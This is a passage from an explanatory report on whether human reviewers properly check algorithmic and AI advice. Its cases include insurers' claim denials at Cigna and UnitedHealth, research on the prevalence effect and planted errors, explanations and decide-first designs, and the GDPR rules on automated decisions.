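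Even so, the county's screeners appear to have corrected for a bias of that kind. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) examined four years of decisions and interviewed staff. The gap between investigation rates for reports about Black and white children was 9%, and would have been 20% if the county had followed the tool alone. Staff described looking at the whole situation and making allowances for the tool's limitations. The smaller gap shows that discretion can reduce a disparity that a score would otherwise have produced, but it does not prove that each decision was better for the child.

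*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examined the first bail decisions that Kentucky judges made under the state's 2011 law. These judges, by contrast, were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants at the same risk level. Judges in whiter counties also followed the new default more often, which widened the racial gap across the state.

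Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different regional trends. This need not conflict with Albright's result, because the two measured different things. A judge can set a harsher first condition for one defendant than for another, and both may still be released before trial. The bias in the overrides is still a problem, because a defendant who has to raise money for bail is worse off than one who does not, even if both are released.

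## Do insurers' doctors review the denials that software proposes?

When an American health insurer refuses to pay for a treatment it considers medically unnecessary, one of its doctors usually has to approve the refusal, and some state laws now require this. The doctor has the training and the authority to overrule any software that proposed the refusal. But the insurer decides how the doctor works. While still putting a doctor's name on every denial, it can send denials over in batches, judge staff by how closely they follow a forecast, or employ too few doctors to read the files.

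Patients have sued Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the largest American insurers, over arrangements of this kind. Much of the public evidence comes from journalists and from the patients' lawyers, and both companies dispute it.

### Cigna's batches

Cigna's PxDx system compares the procedure on a medical bill with the patient's diagnosis. The plaintiffs describe how it works in their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024):

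1. A patient receives treatment, and the clinic or hospital bills Cigna.
2. PxDx checks whether Cigna accepts that procedure for that diagnosis.
3. If the two do not match, the software marks the claim for denial.
4. A Cigna doctor signs off hundreds or thousands of these denials at a time, without opening the patients' files.

The best-known figures come from a 2023 ProPublica investigation that the plaintiffs cite. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors reportedly denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of about 70 doctors full time for the two months. If the figures are right, Cigna had not set aside the time for its doctors to read the files, so telling them to be more careful would have made little difference.

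Reading the files matters for the exceptions that the rule behind a denial gets wrong, though reading every file may add little if the rule is nearly always right. Suzanne Kisting-Leung had an ultrasound in August 2022 because her doctor suspected she was at risk of ovarian cancer, and it revealed a cyst on her ovary. Cigna refused to pay the $198 bill, saying the scan was not medically necessary. According to the complaint, Cigna's own policy treats this scan as necessary for women at increased risk of ovarian cancer. If the codes on the bill did not show why her doctor ordered the scan, someone would have had to open the file to find out.

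Cigna says its critics have misdescribed PxDx. It describes the system as a simple sorting tool, not AI, that checks the codes for common, low-cost procedures and helps doctors get paid faster. Cigna also says that PxDx never denies anyone care because the check happens after treatment. That fits Kisting-Leung's case, since she had already had her scan and the refusal left her with a bill. But Cigna's reply doesn't settle whether its doctors examined the claims they denied, because a doctor can approve the output of a simple lookup table without review as easily as that of a language model.

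Under Cigna's policies, a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, decides whether care is medically necessary. The lawsuit therefore depends partly on whether signing a batch of denials counts as deciding. In 2025, a federal court in California allowed part of the case to continue. At that stage, a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

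### From a predicted stay to a denial

The UnitedHealth case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for older people. After a hospital stay, some patients need daily nursing or rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility. The company naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, reviews whether the insurer should pay for that care and for how long. Its nH Predict tool uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long a patient will stay, how much they will recover and what help they will need afterwards.

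In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in February with sworn statements from staff, UnitedHealth Group maintains that nH Predict is only a guide. About 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses and therapists, follow patients during their stays. They use its forecast to plan for discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment, and to help choose a date for reviewing whether the patient still qualifies for coverage.

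On that date, the coordinator collects the patient's records and either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director. Only the medical directors, who are all licensed physicians, can deny care. UnitedHealth says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

If the process works as the company describes, it is a much better check than batch approval, because a wrong forecast would end someone's coverage only if a coordinator declined to extend the stay and a physician then agreed. It is also better designed than the hiring process in which managers barely looked at low-scoring applicants, because unfavourable decisions get the extra review.

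The forecast can still influence who loses coverage, and when. Suppose two patients are recovering equally slowly, but nH Predict forecasts 17 days for one and 30 for the other. If the coordinator schedules reviews to match, the first patient's coverage is reviewed almost two weeks earlier. Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, states that coordinators set the dates by their own clinical judgement. How often their dates differ from the forecast would show how much that judgement matters.

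Some medical directors may also have seen the forecast before deciding. Druga states that from 2019 until May 2023, staff ran an nH Predict report when they referred a request for admission to a nursing facility to a medical director. UnitedHealth's lawyers cite her statement to support their claim that medical directors "never relied" on the tool to deny such requests. Her statement is narrower than that claim, because she says that naviHealth does not use the reports to deny care but does not say what the doctors did with them before 2023.

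At least one naviHealth doctor cited a forecast when arguing that coverage should end. Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained the records of a patient named Walter, whose predicted stay was 16.6 days. Two days before payment was denied, a medical director cited that estimate in arguing that she had recovered too well to meet Medicare's criteria. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, a naviHealth client, not UnitedHealth. The doctor may also have had sound clinical reasons, and one case isn't enough to tell how often this happened.

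### A target of one per cent

STAT also reported that naviHealth had an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, which InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* attributes to internal documents STAT described. A summary of the series, Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, adds that employees were under pressure to follow the forecasts almost exactly or face dismissal. The patients' lawyers allege similar discipline in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026). UnitedHealth denied the allegation in September in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

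One per cent of Walter's predicted stay is about four hours, so the target makes more sense as an average across many patients. If 100 patients each had a forecast of 16.6 days, their stays could exceed the combined forecast by only 16.6 days in total. One patient who needed an extra 17 days would use up the whole allowance, unless others went home earlier than forecast.

A target like this gives coordinators a reason to agree with the software even when they doubt it. Approving a longer stay moves the average away from the target, and referring the case to a medical director may bring it back. The target could also make nH Predict look more accurate than it is. If staff end stays on the predicted day, recorded stays will roughly match the predictions, whether or not patients were ready to leave. An auditor would have to check what happened to patients afterwards, such as how many returned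 to hospital.

Insurers have legitimate reasons to watch the length of stays. UnitedHealth points out that Congress designed Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and a patient who no longer needs daily nursing does not qualify for that care. If the forecasts were accurate, average stays would match them without any pressure on staff, so the target would be unnecessary and threatening to dismiss people over it would be hard to justify.

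UnitedHealth agreed to produce documents showing that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. It resisted producing the coordinators' performance criteria, arguing that coordinators do not deny care. But those criteria matter because coordinators choose the review dates and decide which cases a doctor sees. A medical director with no financial interest in the outcome could still be reviewing cases that a coordinator sent because of a performance target.

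naviHealth has the equivalent of about 122 full-time medical directors. About 2,000 other clinicians, roughly 16 for each director, can refer cases to them. Whether these doctors have time for a proper review depends on how many cases the clinicians refer.

### Court rulings on nH Predict

The families of two deceased patients brought the case in 2023, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial*. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, had a fractured leg and ankle, and his family alleges that the company stopped covering his nursing care after about 19 days. The other named patients describe similar cut-offs, most after 8 to 14 days. UnitedHealth disputes some of the details. For example, it says its records show that it approved a rehabilitation request that a plaintiff claims it denied.

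In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed. They depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make its decisions, so the plaintiffs could win even if many of the denials were medically correct.

The next major ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 9, 2026), requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors. It does not have to reveal the source code or the underlying data. The magistrate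 judge expressly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

The order also cites a Senate investigation as having "confirmed" that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The judge was explaining why older documents were relevant, and did not rule on what caused the increase. The plaintiffs' figures, 8.7% in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, come from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024) reports that denials rose each year while UnitedHealth was automating its process.

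nH Predict is only one possible explanation for this large increase. naviHealth took over the reviews in the same year that the tool came into use, so a stricter reviewer could have raised the denial rate even without software. UnitedHealth notes that the Senate staff also discussed other tools, including one for authorising care automatically. It adds that it uses nH Predict only for skilled nursing facilities, not for other facilities that provide care after hospital.

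Later steps in the case have not resolved the central question. On September 1, the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The defence, the filed-rate doctrine, generally prevents customers from challenging prices that have gone through a regulator. The plaintiffs claim that members overpaid for their plans because they did not get the human review they were promised (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The defence concerns what the plaintiffs could recover and has no bearing on how the doctors reviewed cases.

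UnitedHealth stated in its September answer that the court had not certified a class. Certification would let the named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, issued in May, Elkins (2026) set a deadline of December 31, 2026, for requesting certification and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. In September she asked the parties to propose new dates, so both may change.

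### What successful appeals show

Critics of automated denials often cite how many are overturned on appeal. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, patients and their doctors appeal roughly 12% of the requests that Medicare Advantage insurers deny, and more than 80% of those appeals succeed. That success rate covers only the denials that were appealed, so it doesn't show that 80% of all denials are wrong.

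Out of 1,000 denials, about 120 lead to an appeal, and about 96 of those appeals succeed. Nobody knows how the other 880 would have fared. If *q* is the share of them that would have succeeded, the share of all denials that an appeal would overturn is 0.096 + 0.88*q*:

| Success rate if patients had appealed the other 880 | Denials overturned per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96 |
| 10% | 184 |
| 40% | 448 |
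| 80% | 800 |
| 100% | 976 |

The figures are therefore compatible with a true share anywhere from about 10% to 98%. It is probably below 80%, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a doctor willing to argue it. But illness and exhaustion may stop people from appealing denials that would have been overturned. The Cigna plaintiffs allege that the company counted on patients not appealing, and they put the appeal rate at about 0.2%. That number comes from a study of plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces in 2021, so it does not show what Cigna expected of its own customers.

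A successful appeal does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. The patient's doctor may have sent records missing from the original request, or the insurer may have given in to avoid further expense. A failed appeal is equally weak evidence that the first review was careful. UnitedHealth acknowledges that Lokken's side appealed and that the company did not cover his later care, and his case is now one of those in dispute.

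The figures also do not isolate the effect of software. They cover many insurers and kinds of treatment, including denials in which no predictive tool played a part. When the plaintiffs cited the 80% figure against UnitedHealth, the company replied that the figure appeared to describe the whole market and denied that it applied to UnitedHealth's own decisions. The figure also concerns requests for advance approval, for which UnitedHealth says it stopped using nH Predict in May 2023.

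Independent doctors could get a better estimate by reviewing a random sample of denials, whether or not the patients appealed. UnitedHealth says it offered the plaintiffs the records of a random sample of the people they want to represent, and that the plaintiffs never responded. Doctors could use such a sample to estimate how many denials were wrong, but it would include only people who lost coverage. To measure how often reviewers overruled the forecast, they would also need the records of patients whose coverage continued past the predicted day.

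## Why do reviewers stop checking, and what makes them check again?

An insurer that gives its doctors no time to read files will not get a proper review from them. But time alone isn't enough. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had time, training in the weaknesses of AI and freedom to disagree, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. Psychologists have studied several reasons why people accept bad advice, and it helps to know which one applies before choosing a remedy. For example, warning reviewers that the system makes mistakes does little to help if they have no practical way to find them.

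### The cost of checking

Skipping a check can be a reasonable choice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of doing a task alone or verifying the machine's answer against the benefits, and tend to rely on the machine when the effort isn't worthwhile. According to the summary of the results in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), participants engaged more when verification took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when they changed this balance between effort and benefit. An explanation that takes as long to follow as the task itself doesn't make checking any more worthwhile.

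In software review, for example, a reviewer can approve an AI system's change to a program with one click, but to check it they have to work out what the change was for, read every altered part and run the tests.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who use AI to draft a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a job that takes 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. A manager who measures only time will think the second analyst is the better worker.

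Lijo also works out how much checking is worth doing. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find an error that is there. The chance of still missing it after *V* minutes is then e^(−*V*/κ). Repairing an error takes *R* minutes, and an error that nobody finds costs *c* minutes later on. The reviewer minimises the total time, including the later cost, by checking until the chance that the draft contains an undiscovered error has fallen to

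κ/(*c* − *R*)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the system's error rate is already below that, checking costs more than it saves. The formula gives these results for three systems:

| System's error rate | Checking time per draft | Error adoption rate | Errors that get through in 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 85 |
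| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 85 |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 50 |

Cutting the system's error rate from 10% to 1% saves the reviewer more than 11 minutes a draft, but just as many errors get through. The reviewer checks less because that is the efficient response to a better system, not out of carelessness. A tool that halved the time needed to find an error would help more, since only about 42 errors would then get through with either of the first two systems.

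The model assumes at most one important error per draft and a particular relationship between time spent and errors found. With other assumptions, the number of errors that get through is no longer exactly constant. Lijo has not tested the prediction on people, although it fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that effort matters.

Automatic citation checkers are an obvious way to make verification easier. *CiteAudit* (2026) presents a tool that uses several AI agents to verify the references in scientific papers, and finds that it detects errors better than existing commercial and open-source tools. *HALLMARK* (2026), a rival benchmark, points out that earlier checkers couldn't be compared directly because they used different measures and test data. Both papers test the software but don't measure whether a lawyer or scientist who has such a tool lets fewer false citations through.

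A quick check can also miss errors that take more work to find. The program used in *GhostCite* (2026), a large study of citations, compares only titles, so it would pass a real paper cited for a claim it does not support. The misdescribed cases in *United States v. Farris* were errors of this kind. In *GhostCite*'s survey of people's own habits, 86.7% said that they verify citations, but 41.5% admitted to risky practices, which suggests that some of them overstated how much they check.

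Even when people do check AI output, they often start with the easier test. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional analysts verifying AI-generated data analyses. The analysts began by looking at what the tool had done, and didn't ask whether the result made sense until something looked wrong. A reviewer who works in that order could miss a wrong result if the method looks plausible.

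### Rare errors

Lijo's reviewer decides to spend less time looking. In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even though searching is their whole task. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% in a 2005 study, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

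The effect can considerably reduce the benefit of a more accurate system. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 10% of them wrong, and reviewers miss 10% of the errors, so 100 errors get through. A new version is wrong only 1% of the time, but because errors are now rare, reviewers miss 30% of them, and 30 get through. The new version makes 90% fewer errors, but the number that get through falls by only 70%. These miss rates are illustrative, though *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that rarity alone has raised miss rates from 10% to 30% or 40% in experiments.

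A particular kind of error can be rare even if the system makes many errors overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a doctor who often corrects misspelled medicine names in AI drafts might still miss a kind of mistake that appears once a year.

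Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell a target from a harmless item did not change reliably. Professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, were affected about as much as novices, so expertise is probably not a sufficient defence. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated. The experiments used images, and the effect could be larger or smaller when people review a legal brief or a risk score.

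Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that the problem is easy to fix. When targets are rare, people get into the habit of answering "absent" and sometimes do so too quickly, so letting them correct their last answer can remove many of the misses. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, accept this for simple searches but note that it did not work for harder ones. Catching a wrong diagnosis or a misread precedent seems closer to a harder search.

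Several other remedies have not solved the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists making people wait before answering, showing them each image in two halves, and using an eye tracker to point out the areas they had not looked at. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven changes, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one improved detection of rare targets. That change inserted short bursts of images in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms.

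### Planted errors as a remedy

Airports use a similar method called threat image projection, which inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. This makes threats seem more common and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require it. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who find too few of the inserted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

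Riz à Porta and colleagues studied a European airport where screeners detected 88% of planted threats. The 12% they missed is equivalent to the error adoption rate for seeded errors in advisory AI, and the airport can calculate it for each screener. Hospitals and courts could likewise plant errors in AI drafts and measure how many each reviewer misses.

The 88% may overstate how well screeners would do with a real bomb. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of the planted images, and about a third seemed unrealistic to them, because the item looked badly placed or was somewhere no attacker would hide it. A screener who learns to recognise the fakes may score well without getting better at finding weapons. Unrealistic images were much less common when the software put the item inside a bag (8% of images) than among loose objects in a tray, so designers can partly avoid the problem. Errors planted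 in AI drafts would also need to be realistic, since a mistake that no real system would make tests the wrong skill.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 images with feedback, either spread through the task or in one block. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

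In a second experiment, participants searched for both T and O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the planted images contained that letter. Eye tracking showed that the planted targets drew people's attention to similar-looking items but did not make them inspect more items overall, which may explain the result. If this carries over to AI review, planting wrong dosages would help doctors notice wrong dosages but do little to help them notice omitted symptoms.

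Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets helped by making targets seem more common, not by providing feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer strengthened the prevalence effect, probably because most of it confirms that nothing was there. A hospital that told its doctors after each case that the AI had been right might therefore make them less watchful.

Chen and Howe had hoped to use planted tumours to improve breast screening. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe compared a laboratory version of this system with one in which a single person read each image and the readers spent the time saved on images with planted targets. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

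Participants searching for simulated tumours found more of them but also raised more false alarms, and the experiments gave no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling tumours from harmless spots. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers, and the participants were young adults without medical training.

Whether more false alarms are acceptable depends on their consequences. At an airport, a false alarm means opening a bag, while in breast screening it can mean a biopsy. For an AI-drafted letter, it means spending a few minutes rechecking a correct sentence. Planted errors may therefore be worth using in drafts even if they only make reviewers more suspicious.

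Some of the more effective laboratory tricks would be hard to use at work. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people became more alert after being told they had missed targets when there were none to find. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets because they did not think they could deceive professional radiologists in a clinic.

### Seeing the answer first

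A reviewer who sees the machine's answer before thinking about the case may never form an independent view. Psychologists call the pull of a first answer anchoring, and clinicians in the Columbia study showed it by deferring more to recommendations that came first. A fluent explanation can make anchoring worse by giving reasons for only one side.

In a controlled experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including the wrong ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce reliance on wrong answers, presumably by giving people a visible reason for doubt. Similarly, *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even specialists trusted wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams.

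Explanations do not always make people accept AI advice more indiscriminately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% without measurably reducing how often people overrode wrong advice. But the effects on correct and wrong advice did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

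A more encouraging result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants saw the AI's answer alone or with some form of support:

| Support | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
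| Answer and its probability | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations improved both kinds of judgement, although participants still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected. The task may explain why these results differ from those of other studies. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check the argument for flaws. But a patient's notes may omit the symptom that would expose a wrong diagnosis, and reading the explanation won't supply it.

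Designers can withhold the AI's answer for a while instead of explaining it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested such designs, known as cognitive forcing. *VArify* lists three versions, in which the system delays its answer, asks the user for an initial judgement, or prompts the user to think about risks and alternatives. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* reports that making people engage with the task before they see the AI's answer has reduced overreliance but required more effort. People may also dislike these designs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite early evidence that users prefer systems that do less to curb their overreliance.

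These drawbacks are a serious obstacle in practice. Organisations usually buy advisory systems to save time, and asking staff to decide first gives them back part of the work. Vendors have little reason to include a design that their customers find annoying. Requiring a first judgement only in a random sample of cases, or where a mistake would be serious, would add less work. Mitchell and colleagues add that a recorded first judgement leaves an audit trail for later analysis.

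### Misjudged reliability

Reviewers who overestimate a system will check it too little. In Lijo's example, a system is wrong 10% of the time, but the reviewer believes it is wrong 1% of the time. The reviewer saves about 12 minutes on each draft but lets through 850 errors in 10,000 drafts instead of 85. Once the extra errors are counted, the mistaken belief leads to a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor would waste only about seven minutes, so it is safer to trust a system too little than too much.

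Lijo tested how an AI reviewer of AI-written briefs responded to a false error rate. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting system's error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. A wrong figure then got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. Human reviewers might respond less abruptly.

If false confidence is the cause, accurate information should help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 Spanish-speaking students to classify images of tissue as diseased or healthy by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. An apparent AI system gave advice on 60 images and was wrong on ten, always on images with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The students then classified more images without it. Before starting, they learned one of three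 things about the system:

| Information about the system | Errors where its advice was wrong | Errors on similar images after it was gone | Average estimate of its error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| None | 29% | 19% | 22% |

Students who read that 20% of the advice was wrong adopted fewer than half as many errors as those who read nothing about accuracy, and they did no worse when the advice was right. But the difference between them and students who read that 80% of the advice was correct was not statistically significant, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the wording matters.

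The last column is harder to explain if misjudged reliability was the cause. The true error rate was 16.7%, and the students given no information estimated it most accurately afterwards, yet they followed bad advice most often. They seem to have noticed roughly how often the system was wrong but not used that knowledge in individual cases. The warning may have worked by making the students who received it more critical from the start.

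In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also helped, so an organisation may not need to know the exact error rate. In a third, people who received both the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked without AI. The task was easy enough for students to do well alone, which favoured the unaided group. On a task where AI improves people's accuracy, people who are warned could do better than those who work alone or accept the AI's advice without checking it.

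Experience does not necessarily correct a wrong belief about a system either. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictional patients whom an AI system had labelled highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Although the physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately, they still judged the drug more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients, rating it 69.5 out of 100 for them and 51 for the others, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

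The physicians' decisions helped to hide the mistake. They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover, only because more of the first group got an effective drug. A physician who compared only the overall recovery rates would conclude that the labels were right. To see that they were wrong, the physician had to compare the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients. Risk scores have the same problem whenever officials act on them and then judge them by the results.

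An organisation is better placed than an individual reviewer to measure reliability, but it needs a large sample. Lijo calculates that 352 drafts would have to pass a full check without an error before anyone could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%, the threshold at which checking stops being worthwhile. Thirty good drafts in a row are much weaker evidence of reliability than they may seem to a doctor.

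### Workload, responsibility and skill

Letting people correct a system can make them use it more without making the results more accurate. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs), Sele and Chugunova describe asking 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict other people's maths scores from short profiles. The students chose between advice from a statistical model and advice from equally accurate humans. When they had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust it raised that share by seven percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions.

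The students' adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust advice with a large error than advice with a small one, and tended to make smaller changes when they did, so this kind of human check fails in the cases that matter most. But the students had no expertise in the task and little information beyond the profiles, unlike the Allegheny County screeners, who knew things about each family that the score did not reflect. Sele and Chugunova expect the result to depend on the reviewer's knowledge and the system's reliability.

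Correcting the machine often takes more work than agreeing with it, and in the labelling experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, this extra work discouraged corrections. Workplace rules can add to the work, sometimes for good reasons. Allegheny County, for example, requires a supervisor's approval for some overrides. An organisation could even out the effort by asking reviewers for a short reason when they accept advice as well as when they override it, at least in a sample of cases.

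Reviewers also need an incentive to find mistakes. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an output should not benefit from its approval, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Those would include the target that naviHealth allegedly set for its care coordinators. The proposals are sensible, but the paper is a position paper and does not test them.

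Even a motivated reviewer may gradually lose the skill to check. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a system does, the less people practise the task they must take over when it fails. Bengio and colleagues cite a decline in clinicians' unaided tumour detection, which suggests that the loss can begin within months. Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular practice without AI, but this may not be enough if people have also picked up the system's mistakes. After the AI was removed in Vicente and Matute's first experiment, students who had read nothing about accuracy still misclassified 19% of the kind of image it had got wrong, but only 3% of the mirror-image kind.

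An AI agent may ask its user for permission many times during one job. After enough harmless requests, people stop paying attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They suggest reserving requests for decisions that need human judgement, leaving simple checks to software, grouping related actions to be reviewed together, and giving reviewers breaks or a change of task. Employers could also plant errors and send anyone who misses them for a break or retraining. However, grouping requests helps only if somebody reads the group. Cigna's doctors allegedly approved denials in batches, which removed the review.

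### Tests in real service

Few of these remedies have been tested on people doing their normal jobs:

| Remedy | Main setting of the evidence | What remains to be tested |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Routine use at airports; laboratory searches | Whether they help reviewers catch real AI errors |
| Fewer interruptions | Penda's clinics, as part of a wider redesign | How much the reduction in alerts contributed |
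| A second independent reader | Routine breast screening; laboratory searches | How well it works for written AI advice |
| Automatic citation checks | Benchmarks of the software | Whether users let fewer errors through |
| Explanations | Experiments with test questions and similar tasks | Whether the gains last in daily work |
| Deciding first | Experiments | Whether staff will keep doing it |
| Warnings about errors | Experiments with students | Whether professionals stop noticing them |
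| Breaks, rotation and unaided practice | Proposals for users of AI agents | Their effect on error adoption |

Threat image projection has been in use by far the longest, but airports mostly use it to train and monitor staff. Its detection rates come from planted threats, and real bombs are too rare to show directly whether it helps screeners find more of them. AI errors are common enough to allow a more direct test. A hospital could give a warning or a decide-first screen to randomly chosen staff, then have independent experts count the errors remaining in everyone's finished work. Penda has already randomised its clinicians to work with or without an AI tool, and the same method could compare two versions of the human check.

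## When does the law treat advice as an automated decision?

Several laws impose lighter duties when a person makes the final decision. The same software may therefore be subject to strict rules in one office and few in another, depending on what staff do with its output. An organisation can qualify for these lighter duties without testing whether its human check works.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the company had automatically deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud or who had low customer ratings, and had not told drivers enough about the process. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined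 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber has appealed.

If Uber's staff had properly reviewed each case before deactivating the account, the ban on fully automated decisions would not have applied. It is harder to say whether it would have applied if they had only clicked "approve".

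### Credit scores and Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing an online credit application is one example. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

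European regulators said in 2017 guidelines that a decision can be "solely" automated under Article 22 even if a human was involved. Otherwise, a single click would be enough to avoid the article. In a 2019 summary of its own and the European guidance, the ICO explained that reviewers need the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation, and must weigh it rather than apply it routinely.

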